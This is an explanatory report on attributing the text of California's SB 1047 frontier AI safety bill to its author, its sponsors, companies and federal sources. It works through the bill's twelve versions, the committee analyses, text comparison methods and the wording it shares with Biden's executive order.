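# Tracing Who Shaped the Text of Frontier AI Bills: Amendments, Letters and Lobbying Records, with SB 1047 as the Main Case

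## What does it mean to say that someone shaped a bill's text?

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a 2024 California bill that would have required the developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. While the legislature was considering the bill, its critics gave two different accounts of where its wording came from. *The Conflict of Interest at the Heart of CA's AI Bill* (Gorrell, 2024), an article for Pirate Wires, reported that the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a safety nonprofit, "helped draft the bill", and later went further, saying the group wrote it "in all but name". The second account came in mid-August, when the senator carrying the bill had just amended it after the AI company Anthropic wrote to propose changes. In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial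 California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI objected that the changes served "to appease a couple of leading AI companies".

The two accounts concern different versions of the text, so both could be right. Both could also be wrong, or right only in a weak sense of "wrote". Each is an attribution claim, meaning a claim that a named actor is the source or the cause of particular wording in a bill. Testing such a claim requires first settling what it means, because "shaped" can mean at least four things, which require different evidence.

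### The bill and its path

The text that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, plus expensive modifications of such models. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol, a written plan for testing the model and preventing "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; similar harm from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; or anything of comparable gravity. A developer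 could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year, and developers would report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue, and a violation that did harm or put public safety in imminent danger carried a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30 per cent for a repeat. The bill also protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters identify their biggest customers, and set up a Board of Frontier Models and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

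Much of SB 1047 was different in the spring. The bill had twelve versions: the one Senator Scott Wiener introduced, ten amended versions and the final one. Anyone who asks who wrote it therefore has to say which version they mean. The dates and votes below come from the action history in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill in the Senate |
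| 20 March to 16 May | Five amended versions appear as the bill goes through three Senate committees |
| 21 May | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 5 June to 3 July | Three more versions appear in the Assembly, the other house |
| 15 August | The Assembly Appropriations Committee approves it with amendments, 11–3; the new text follows on 19 August |
| 22 August | The Assembly makes the last amendments on the floor |
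| 28 August | The Assembly passes it, 48–16 |
| 29 August | The Senate accepts the Assembly's changes, 30–9 |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes it |

Even the vote counts need checking. Two press releases from Wiener's office at the time, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, gave tallies of 49–15 and 29–9. Those figures are one vote off the recorded ones, and later accounts have repeated them.

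### Who was involved

The people and organisations with a possible hand in the twelve texts were these:

- Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, carried the bill.
- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three sponsors, is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit under the researcher Dan Hendrycks that regards AI as a possible cause of human extinction.
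- Economic Security California Action, the second sponsor, is a progressive nonprofit. Its letter of support dwelt on the hold that Amazon, Google and Microsoft have over cloud computing and large models.
- Encode Justice, the third, is a youth movement for AI regulation.
- Six legislative committees, three in each house, heard the bill. Their staff write a public analysis before each hearing, and a committee can propose amendments of its own.
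- The AI companies split. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account rests on anonymous supporters of the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's X.AI backed it, and Anthropic came round after Wiener took up some of its suggestions.
- Trade associations opposed it from early on. The staff analysis for the first hearing, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), has nine of them on the opposing side, among them the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress.
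- The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator campaigned against it in public.

The words "author" and "sponsor" mislead readers who know Congress better than the California legislature. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sponsored Bills* (Micheli, 2024) explains that in Congress, the sponsor is the legislator whose name is on the bill. In California that legislator is the author, and the sponsor is usually an outside person or group who brought the idea or the language to the legislator. The California State Senate's *Glossary Of Terms* defines a sponsor as anyone, inside the legislature or out, "who develops a measure and advocates its passage". Wiener was therefore the author of SB 1047 regardless of who wrote it, and the Action Fund's title of sponsor doesn't show how much of the text it wrote. When a podcast host asked Nathan Calvin, the Action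 Fund's senior policy counsel, whether "the author" meant Wiener, Calvin said it did and added that the Action Fund gave technical advice while Wiener's office made the final decisions.

The Legislative Counsel, the legislature's own legal office, drafts all California bills and amendments, even when a sponsor has already written out every line. When people say that a nonprofit or a company wrote a bill, they mean that the office kept that organization's words, or its choices, more or less intact.

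Some critics of sponsored bills go further and say that the sponsor gets to "call all of the shots". Micheli thinks they misunderstand the process, and points out that the author's staff prepare committee materials, deal with opponents and answer the press. That is a fair description of the workload, but staff could do all of it without choosing any of the bill's wording.

### Four claims in one verb

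Suppose a senator introduces a bill requiring makers of electric-bicycle batteries to report every battery fire to the state within 24 hours. On 1 May the Battery Guild, a trade group, writes to the senator asking for 72 hours. An amended version published on 20 May gives makers 72 hours, and a newspaper reports that the Guild shaped the bill.

The newspaper might mean that the Guild drafted the words. Showing this requires a Guild document written before 20 May that contains all or most of the clause, such as a letter proposing language or a marked-up draft in an email. The phrase "72 hours" is too short and too common to prove anything on its own. A forty-word clause with an odd definition of "fire" would be much stronger evidence, unless the Guild and the senator's office had both copied it from a third text.

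The Guild may instead have supplied the idea while someone else wrote the text. Perhaps one of its members complained about the deadline at a meeting in March and the senator's staff took note. The evidence for this is the earliest dated appearance of the idea and a route from there to the senator's office. Common sources are a problem here too, and a bigger one for ideas than for wording. If a federal rule on defective products already gave manufacturers 72 hours, the Guild and the staff could each have taken the number from that rule without ever speaking.

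A more modest reading is that the Guild asked for a change and the change then appeared in the bill. This can be established by comparing two dated documents, the letter and the next version of the text, which is called request matching. It is the easiest of the four claims to prove, but also easy to overstate. If the Guild also asked in its letter for lower fines and an exemption for small firms, and got neither, the headline "amended at the Guild's request" would still be true, even though the Guild got only one of the three changes it wanted.

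The last reading is that the text would have been different without the Guild. This is probably what most readers take "shaped" to mean, and it is by far the hardest to show, because it concerns something that did not happen. If the fire chiefs had asked for 72 hours in April, and the committee's staff had already called 24 hours unworkable, the amendment might have been the same even if the Guild had never written. The Guild's request would still match it perfectly. Stronger evidence would be testimony from the people who made the decision, internal drafts from before 1 May, or a similar bill elsewhere on which the Guild did not comment.

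A stronger claim among the four can be true even when the weaker ones are false. For example, a senator who expects the Guild to kill her bill might put 72 hours into the first version to prevent that. The Guild would then be the reason for the number, even though there would be no Guild draft, letter or amendment to find.

Statements about SB 1047 shift between these senses, often within a paragraph. Gorrell's "helped draft" refers to the wording. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* describes a request and a change. Anthropic had suggested removing the Attorney General's power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe, and the amended bill removed it. A critic in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* made the counterfactual claim that companies like Anthropic had "played a significant role in watering down these regulations". Wiener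 made a claim about ideas when he told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in April that the bill's duties were "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers". If he is right, AI companies supplied much of the bill's substance, though several of the largest later opposed it.

Three kinds of evidence help test whether someone shaped a bill's text. Comparing successive versions of the bill with dated letters from interested organisations shows what changed and who had asked for it. Text-matching software finds shared wording so long or precise that the two documents are unlikely to have been drafted independently. Lobbying disclosures, which those who pay for lobbying must file periodically, list how much they spent and the bills they lobbied on or the agencies they lobbied.

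### What hangs on the answer

One fear about AI regulation is capture, meaning that the rules end up serving a few large developers at the expense of their competitors or the public. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, found this fear widespread in July, before the August amendments. The Chamber of Progress had already argued in the spring that the bill would "entrench the largest incumbent players". Astral Codex Ten thought the charge no longer held once OpenAI, Meta and Google came out against the bill. Their opposition is good evidence that they did not want the bill as a whole, but it has no bearing on Anthropic and is poor evidence about particular clauses, since a company can win the amendment it asked for and still oppose the rest.

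Anthropic's responsibility for weakening the bill depends largely on what would have happened without its request. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says the company's request led to the limit on suing before harm is imminent or has occurred, and judges that the change "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. Supporters of the stronger version might blame Anthropic for its loss. But Christian Grose, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Los Angeles Times that some of the August changes might make the bill more likely to pass. If the stronger version lacked the votes anyway, its supporters have reason to blame the Assembly instead.

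The charge against the nonprofits is partly about money. The Center for AI Safety had received around $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement much concerned with AI's risk to humanity. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells AI safety tools, and Gorrell argued that he stood to profit from a bill that required audits. Hendrycks answered that Gray Swan had no plans to offer audits of that kind. Gorrell's argument depends on the audit requirement, so it matters where that requirement came from. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April called for audits only "as appropriate". In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) listed mandatory outside audits among the committee's own proposed amendments. The Action Fund may have asked the committee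 for them, but that would need separate evidence.

Both charges raise the question of who is in a position to set safety rules for this technology. The Senate analysis quoted a newspaper report that Meta was aiming to buy 350,000 specialised AI chips, while Stanford's language-processing group had 68, and that in 2022 industry produced 32 significant machine-learning models to academia's three. A legislature that wants technically competent rules has few places to go for advice, and many of the people it can ask have a stake in the answer. Wiener told Goldman that people in the industry had suggested amendments, "some of which we incorporated, some of which we don’t agree with". Andrew Ng, the former head of Google Brain and an opponent of the bill, also gave Wiener feedback, but felt that the changes did not respond to it. Outsiders clearly influenced SB 1047, but people dispute whose advice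 got into which clauses. That dispute still matters after the veto because in 2025 Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as "a pared-down version of SB 1047".

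## What records does a California bill leave as it changes?

The legislature publishes every version of a bill, but the requests behind the changes may never become public. Much of what happens between a request and the next version also leaves no public record. One very small amendment to SB 1047 shows how much of this history a reader can recover.

### Two words that should not have been there

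The text of 20 March 2024 applied the bill to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". Read literally, that test excluded a model trained in 2025. The bill could cover such a model only through a looser second test, which asked whether it was likely to perform as well as a model trained with that many operations in 2024. By 8 April, the first test no longer included the words "in 2024", so the bill covered more models. Someone comparing the two texts might suspect that a safety group had asked for the change and the committee had agreed.

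Senate Judiciary Committee staff gave a more mundane explanation in the first footnote of their analysis. They wrote that an earlier round of drafting had left language in the definition "that was intended to be taken out", and that the bill's author had agreed to remove it. Wording can stay in a bill by accident, as it did here, without anyone having a motive for it.

Wiener's staff, a sponsor, a committee consultant or an opponent's lawyer could have been the first to notice the mistake; the footnote mentions only the author, who agreed to the fix. People ask for changes by letter, at meetings and by phone. A letter to the committee leaves a dated copy in its files, but researchers can trace a remark at a meeting only if someone wrote it down and later released the note.

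Next the author's office or the committee's staff takes the change to the Legislative Counsel, whose attorneys fit it to the state's codes and fix the numbering and cross-references. They also write the digest, the summary at the top of each version. Outsiders don't see the instructions sent to the Legislative Counsel or the drafts it sends back. This correspondence would be the best proof that a company's lawyer had supplied a clause word for word. The attorneys may also reword what they receive, so a clause can do what a company asked for without using any of the company's wording.

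The committee stage is much more open. Staff dated their analysis 29 March, and the committee heard the bill on 2 April. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a tracking service's page on the bill, gives the vote as 9–0 with two members absent. The vote covered the bill and its amendments together, so it doesn't show what any of the nine thought about the words "in 2024". The committee reported the bill to the full Senate on 4 April. On 8 April the Senate adopted the amendments at the bill's second reading, normally a formality, and the new text appeared.

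Many amendments leave less of a record than this one. A legislator can amend their own bill while it is waiting in a committee, with no hearing and no vote on the change. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2024) records the version of 30 April only with the words "From committee with author's amendments" and a note that the bill had gone back to the Appropriations Committee. The entry gives neither the subject of the amendments nor the reason for them.

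The record of a floor amendment can be just as brief. On 22 August the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) recorded the last changes to SB 1047 as "Amendments read and adopted", the same words it used for dozens of other bills that day. Earlier that morning members had voted 46–15 to suspend the rules so that the house could adopt floor amendments submitted that day or the next and send the bills straight to print. The Chief Clerk keeps the amendments on file and supplies them on request, so a researcher can get the exact text that the Assembly adopted, but not a record of the negotiation that led to it.

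### The twelve versions

The table below follows the official bill history, as reproduced in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The California Legislature printed all ten amendment dates at the top of the finished bill, so any such list can be checked against it.

| Version | Date in 2024 | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February | Introduction in the Senate |
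| 2 | 20 March | Author's amendments, before the Senate Judiciary hearing |
| 3 | 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee, after its vote of 2 April |
| 4 | 16 April | Author's amendments, before the Senate Governmental Organization hearing |
| 5 | 30 April | Author's amendments, before the Senate Appropriations hearing |
| 6 | 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee |
| 7 | 5 June | Author's amendments, before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection hearing |
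| 8 | 20 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, after its vote of 18 June |
| 9 | 3 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee, after its vote of 2 July |
| 10 | 19 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee, after its vote of 15 August |
| 11 | 22 August | Amendments on the Assembly floor |
| 12 | 3 September | Enrolled bill, the final text prepared for the governor |

The right-hand column describes procedure, which is a poor guide to who wanted a change. The committee amendment of 8 April, for example, corrected a slip in Wiener's own earlier amendments. An author's amendment, meanwhile, may carry out what a company, a sponsor or a committee chair has demanded, since all of them have reason to settle with the author before a hearing. The history does rule out some explanations. The Governmental Organization Committee passed the bill unchanged on 23 April, so its vote cannot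 account for the text of 16 April, though its members or staff may have asked Wiener for changes beforehand.

The dates also show when the public could read what legislators had decided. The official text appeared four days after the Assembly Appropriations Committee's vote, and the next legislative analysis is dated 21 August.

### How to compare two versions

The legislature's amended versions show deleted words in strikethrough and new words in italics. Copies on other websites often lose this styling, so old and new words run together. One copy of the 16 April text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), defines "covered guidance" as "any either of the following" and lists three items. The reader has to work out that "either" replaced "any", and that one of the three items must therefore have been deleted too.

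Comparing two clean texts by computer is safer. The standard method finds the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. Words outside this series count as deletions if they are in the old text and as additions if they are in the new one.

To find the series, the program fills in a grid with a row for each old word and a column for each new one. Each cell, L(i, j), holds the length of the longest series shared by the first i old words and the first j new ones. If old word i matches new word j, L(i, j) is L(i−1, j−1) + 1. If they differ, it is the larger of L(i−1, j) and L(i, j−1). Cells outside the grid count as zero.

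The definition of "artificial intelligence model" makes a convenient exercise. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the version of 8 April, contains both the old wording and the new. The old definition opened with "a machine-based system", the new one with "an engineered or machine-based system". The first corner of the grid looks like this:

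| | an | engineered | or | machine-based | system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **machine-based** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **system** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The 2 in the last cell means that the openings share two words in order, "machine-based system". The whole definition had 34 words before the change and has 37 after it, so the full grid would have 1,258 cells, but there is a shortcut for doing it by hand. Both versions contain the same block of 23 words, from "that, for explicit or implicit objectives" to "virtual environments". Both also contain the phrase "operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it came before the block in the old definition and comes after it in the new one. A common subsequence must keep its words in order, so it cannot include both the block and the phrase. Keeping the block, which is longer, and adding "machine-based system" in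 front gives a longest common subsequence of 25 words.

The comparison therefore shows nine deletions (34 − 25) and twelve additions (37 − 25). Six words appear in both counts because the phrase about autonomy moved. Apart from that move, "engineered or" was added, "a" became "an", and a system "designed to" operate with some autonomy became one that "may" do so. The official version makes the change look even bigger because its drafters struck the whole definition and inserted a new one.

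The comparison doesn't show where the new words came from, but "engineered or machine-based system" is a phrase from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, and the Senate Judiciary Committee staff had quoted NIST's definition in their analysis. The staff had also urged the legislature to harmonise the definitions in its dozens of AI bills, so the most likely explanation is that the committee wanted a common definition. Anyone who found the same phrase in a company's letter would have to rule out NIST as the source for both the letter and the bill.

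### Changes that look larger or smaller than they are

A quick comparison can make the changes in the 16 April version look larger than they are. Wiener renamed a central concept, changing "positive safety determination" to "limited duty exemption", and every use of the term throughout the bill shows up as a change. Because the definitions are in alphabetical order, the renamed one moved from (s) to (o) and pushed four others down a letter. A comparison of the two texts therefore shows a definition of about 65 words deleted in one place and another added elsewhere, although only five of the words differ. Another edit removed the hyphen from "non-covered".

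Some substantive changes are easy to miss among the other edits. "Shall" was changed to "may" in the provision on determining whether a model qualified as safe before training it, so developers no longer had to make that determination. Practices recognised by experts in universities and nonprofits were removed from the industry practices that developers had to follow. A new clause required developers to explain how their tests accounted for the possibility that someone would use a covered model to create another one. The Legislative Counsel's digest includes the switch from "require" to "authorize" but omits the narrower list of practices, so it is no substitute for reading the text.

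A reader may also mistake a real change for renumbering if a drafter moves a duty from one section to another and softens a word in it. The reader can avoid this by pairing the moved passages by hand and comparing each pair separately. Software that searches many documents for shared passages can help find the pairs.

Until 16 April, SB 1047's heading still called it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence *Systems* Act, while its first section named it the *Models* Act. The change to the heading only made it match the text, though it can look more important.

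Large amendments create a different difficulty, because one version may combine the wishes of several people. The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) show that the text of 19 August removed the Frontier Model Division, the new state office that would have overseen developers. It also moved the start of mandatory outside audits from 2028 to 2026. An opponent of state oversight might have asked for the first change but is unlikely to have asked for the second. Anyone testing a claim that somebody "got the August amendments" therefore has to split it up clause by clause.

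### How to read a committee analysis

Committee analyses are the best public source for the reasons behind a change. FastDemocracy lists thirteen for SB 1047. Two are from the Assembly Judiciary Committee, dated 29 June and 1 July, so a citation should give the date as well as the committee.

The heading matters because it identifies which text staff were describing. The analysis for the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 18 June carries the line "As proposed to be amended". Its summary describes amended text that had not yet been printed, which staff attached in full at the end. A reader who mistook the summary for a description of the 5 June version would credit Wiener with provisions that the committee was only then proposing.

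Staff usually explain the amendments they propose. In June, for example, they argued that a regulator should be able to update the bill's computing thresholds. They noted that a developer who retrained someone else's covered model became responsible for it only after using nearly a third of the bill's computing threshold for a new model, yet OpenAI had reported that its models began to behave differently after training on 50 to 100 examples. An argument like this is good evidence of what persuaded the staff, or of what they thought would persuade members, but someone outside may still have suggested the amendment.

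In the same analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that Wiener had promised to keep working with it on enforcement, whistleblowers, the Board of Frontier Models, where the public computing cluster would be housed, and the bill's terminology. An August change to the text on one of these subjects might therefore have fulfilled a promise made in June, even if a company had written in July to ask for it.

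Parts of the analyses are not neutral. The privacy committee's staff took a side on whether the bill was reasonable when they called its requirements "not onerous" and "the bare minimum" that Californians should expect. Their account of what their own amendments did is more dependable, because anyone can check it against the attached text.

Quoted letters also need care because staff choose the passages. The Senate Judiciary analysis quotes only extracts, mostly without dates, so readers know only that the letters were written before the analysis came out. Some writers may have been responding to the February text, which Wiener had already amended. The extracts can still contain precise requests. In one, the writers feared that private donations would give large technology companies influence over the public computing cluster, and asked Wiener to limit the donors' role. Readers can check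 that request against every later version of the bill.

The lists of supporters and opponents at the end of the analysis, which CalMatters reproduces, are cruder. They name 41 supporters and, as opponents, the nine trade associations, although one of the nine, the Chamber of Progress, praised the plan for a public computing cluster. Staff wrote in their summary that "labor organizations" supported the bill, but the list contains only one, a council of ironworkers. Neither list includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. These companies could have spoken to Wiener's office without sending the committee a formal position, or left the matter to a trade association, so their absence is not evidence that they were silent in the spring.

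### What stays private

California's Legislative Open Records Act gives the public a right to inspect the legislature's records but exempts most of those needed to establish who shaped a bill's text. The legislature may withhold preliminary drafts, correspondence of members and their staff, and records held by the Legislative Counsel, except its public database of bills. Official committee files on bills are open to inspection.

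Whether the public can see a letter may therefore depend on who receives it. If a company writes to the committee, its letter goes into a file that anyone may ask to read. If it sends the same letter only to the author, the legislature can refuse to release it, and the public will then see it only if the company or the author publishes it. The legislature can also refuse to release a proposed clause emailed to the author's staff. Conversations between the staff of the author, the committee and the interested groups may leave no document to ask for. Lobbying reports can show that an organisation paid people to work on a bill, but not what those people asked for.

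These rules bias the evidence toward groups that write to committees or publish their letters, because researchers can compare those letters with the bill's text. Groups that can simply telephone the author's office may leave no record. A count of adopted requests will therefore tend to overstate the influence of groups that write and understate that of groups that call.

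## Who wrote the first version of SB 1047?

The official history of SB 1047 begins on 7 February 2024 with a complete nineteen-page text. The legislature publishes no records from the earlier drafting stage, when someone chose the definitions, duties and penalties and designed a new state office. The accusation that the Center for AI Safety or its director, Dan Hendrycks, wrote the bill is about those months. The available evidence is testimony from people who were involved, or close to those who were, and older documents that contain the same provisions.

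### The charge and the replies

Gorrell made the charge in Pirate Wires in mid-July 2024, in an article about what he saw as Hendrycks's conflict of interest. His main evidence on authorship was a May podcast interview in which Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund, the Center's lobbying arm, recalled that Wiener had published a bill of intent the year before and then "approached us and the other co-sponsors for help fleshing that out". Gorrell also mentioned a detailed thread that Hendrycks posted in defence of the bill soon after its introduction, and his testimony for it on 2 July, but offered no draft, email or marked-up copy. The thread and testimony show that Hendrycks knew the text well, as one would expect of the head of a sponsoring organisation.

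Dean Ball repeated the charge for the same outlet in August, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, and called Hendrycks the bill's "intellectual driving force". He referred readers to Gorrell's article for the details, so he is not a second source. Ball added that Open Philanthropy, the Center's main funder, had also given about $5 million to the pro-housing movement that Wiener champions, including $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of his housing bills. That might help explain why Wiener listened to people from the same circles about AI, but it doesn't show who wrote any clause.

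One detail in Ball's account even counts against his claim. He wrote that the Center had proposed strict rules earlier that year for models trained with more than 10^23 operations. SB 1047's threshold was a thousand times higher. If the Center had been free to write the bill it wanted, it presumably would have chosen a threshold closer to its own, unless it thought such a bill could not pass.

Calvin had a reason to describe the Action Fund as a technical adviser to Wiener's office, since a bill looks better when it is seen as a senator's work rather than a lobby's. His description also contradicts Gorrell less than it seems to, because a sponsor could draft every clause and the senator could still make the final decision on each one.

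Calvin went further in August on 80,000 Hours, a podcast with ties to Effective Altruism, saying that the three sponsors had worked on "putting additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions. He added that some legislators defer a lot to the people they work with, but that Wiener was "very deeply in the details". Calvin was speaking from direct knowledge to a friendly audience, and he described more than giving advice. His account is the best public evidence that the sponsors contributed to the text.

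Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, wrote after the veto that it "owes much of its specifics and support" to the three sponsors. His account relied on anonymous supporters of the bill. He was guessing about the Center for AI Safety's role when he wrote that he "imagine[s]" it supplied technical expertise. He was more definite about Economic Security California Action, the progressive nonprofit among the sponsors. He credited its parent network with inventing CalCompute, the public computing cluster, and wrote that "apparently" someone had made a deal to combine its wish list with that of the safety groups, though the dates don't fit that story well.

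### From SB 294 to SB 1047

Wiener said in an August 2024 podcast that he had started working on the subject a year and a half earlier, about a year before the bill (Frazier, Wiener and Patja 2024, *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047*). According to a New York Times report quoted in Astral Codex Ten, he got the idea from "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds that a former girlfriend of his own once went to Wiener's office to explain the risks.

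On 13 September 2023, Wiener published SB 294, a bill of intent. Such a bill states what the legislature means to do and invites comment, but it cannot go through the normal process until someone fills in the text. TIME reported that Wiener had drafted the bill and that it was under three pages long. The bill proposed duties for developers whose models needed more than a certain amount of computing power, but did not specify the amount. Wiener told TIME that he had not decided whether companies or individual employees should be liable, or which agency should be in charge.

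The outline nevertheless contained most of the later bill's main parts. The press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, describes safety plans, a body to review them, audits, liability for developers who failed to take precautions, identity checks on cloud customers, and CalCompute. It names one organisation that the office consulted, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. It doesn't mention any of the three groups that later sponsored SB 1047.

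According to Calvin, Wiener approached those groups after publishing SB 294, whereas in California groups usually approach the legislator. It is less clear whether the Center created the Action Fund before or after Wiener's invitation to co-sponsor the bill. Calvin said in May that the Center created it partly because policymakers, including Wiener, kept making inquiries. He later told Pirate Wires that this happened after Wiener "approached us about being a co-sponsor". The outlet then appended a note and revised its account to say that Wiener contacted the Center, the Center set up the Action Fund, and Wiener then invited the Action Fund to be a sponsor. Calvin's wording implies that the invitation came before the Action Fund existed. Calvin and Pirate Wires, though on opposite sides of the dispute, agree that Wiener made the first approach.

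The date of that first approach isn't public. Wiener's office said he had consulted "a broad array of experts in industry and academia" before September 2023, and the Center may have been among them. So the outline's appearance before the sponsors joined is good evidence, though not proof, that they didn't originate it.

Wiener's office had planned to turn SB 294 into a full bill by January, but he introduced the full text in February under a new number, SB 1047. Anyone who compares only the versions of SB 1047 will therefore miss the first draft of its ideas, which is in SB 294.

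### Passages from federal texts

Between the two bills, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Wiener told KQED that SB 1047 drew heavily on it, and the wording bears him out. The order, as the Federal Register (2023) printed it, told companies to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold in the bill as introduced shares a run of fifteen consecutive words with the order's. Other passages match almost as closely:

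| Subject | Executive order | SB 1047 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the network in a computing cluster | "data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s" | "data center networking of over 100 gigabits" |
| Contact details of a cloud customer | "electronic mail address and telephonic contact information used to verify a foreign person's identity" | "email address and telephonic contact information used to verify a prospective customer's identity" |
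| Records of use | "the date and time of each such access or administrative action" | "the date and time of each access or administrative action" |

The first row contains a mistake that looks like a copying error. "Gbit/s" means gigabits per second, which is a rate, but "gigabits" alone is an amount of data and can't describe a network's speed. Whoever wrote out the abbreviation probably dropped the "/s". The Senate Judiciary Committee staff's summary of the March version has "gigabits per second".

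The customer checks also follow the order's list of records item by item: identity, means of payment, contact details, and internet addresses with times of access. The payment item shares seventeen consecutive words with the order's, ending with the customer's virtual currency wallet, and the match is too close to be a coincidence. But the order dealt with foreigners who opened cloud accounts through foreign resellers, whereas SB 1047 applied to any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model. The bill also required the operator to ask about the customer's business purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to shut everything down in an emergency.

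SB 294 included the idea of checking cloud customers more than six weeks before Biden signed the order, so the order could be the source of the wording but not of the idea.

The bill's first definition of an "artificial intelligence model" came from federal law too. Two ten-word phrases on what such a system can do match the definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2020, which the Senate Judiciary Committee staff quoted in their analysis. The staff noted that Biden's order cited that definition, so a drafter working from the order would have come across it there.

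The wording SB 1047 shares with the executive order is the strongest link in this case, but it identifies only the source document, not who copied from it. Wiener's staff, the Action Fund or the Legislative Counsel could have done so. If the Action Fund did, it wrote those clauses in the ordinary sense of the word, even though it invented nothing in them.

The link to the order is looser for the harms that the bill was meant to prevent, and rests on Calvin's testimony and a general resemblance. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that the bill's three main categories of harm were the same as the order's: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The order's questions to companies cover biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication, but the bill defines its harms in different words and sets a minimum of $500 million in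 damage, which the order does not.

### The safety protocol and the new state office

The most important duty in the February text was to adopt a safety and security protocol. The developer had to name the tests and results that would rule out a dangerous capability, describe when it would shut the model down, and give enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests.

Calvin described the bill as writing companies' voluntary commitments into law, such as those made to the White House and in Seoul. The Seoul commitments date from May 2024, so they cannot have influenced the February text. *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, the release his office issued with SB 1047, also said that California developers had made voluntary commitments on cybersecurity and on testing what their models could do, and that the bill's precautions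 were "in line with industry-leading best practices". The bill's sponsor and its author thus agree that it drew on voluntary commitments. Both were also trying to persuade companies that the bill asked for nothing new, so they had a reason to stress the connection.

SB 294 had already called for plans from developers that stated which risks they were testing for and how they would respond to warning signs. In the release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Christiano praises this feature, policies under which companies look for early signs of dangerous capabilities and react to them. ARC is the only organisation identified in the release as having been consulted, so its claim to some part in this idea is better documented than the Center for AI Safety's. But this is an inference from what Christiano, ARC's founder, chose to praise, because the release doesn't include ARC's advice.

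Some of the February text has no obvious earlier source. One example is the "positive safety determination", a developer's finding that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability in its model, with a margin for safety. A developer who could make that finding was exempt from most of the bill's duties. Another example is the design of the Frontier Model Division. SB 294 had left the choice of regulator open, and Government Technology's *California Bill Could Create Agency to Regulate AI* reported that it could be a new agency or an existing one. The February text placed a new division inside the Department of Technology. Its tasks included publishing anonymised incident reports, advising the governor on AI emergencies and proposing model jury instructions for lawsuits.

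Somebody worked out these provisions between September and February, when, by Calvin's account, the sponsors were adding technical detail. They are the part of the bill most likely to contain the Action Fund's own drafting. But Wiener had also promised to consult researchers, industry leaders, security experts and labour leaders during the autumn, so others could also have suggested them.

### CalCompute and uniform pricing

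SB 294 casts doubt on Alexander's claim that Economic Security invented CalCompute, because the bill contained the cluster, under that name, before Wiener sought out his sponsors. Wiener's office said at the time that the cluster built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Its stated purpose hardly changed between September 2023, when it was for research into the "safe and secure development" of large AI systems, and February 2024, when it was for research into their "safe and secure deployment". The February text added the aim of "fostering equitable innovation", which sounds more like Economic Security, but many people in California politics use similar language.

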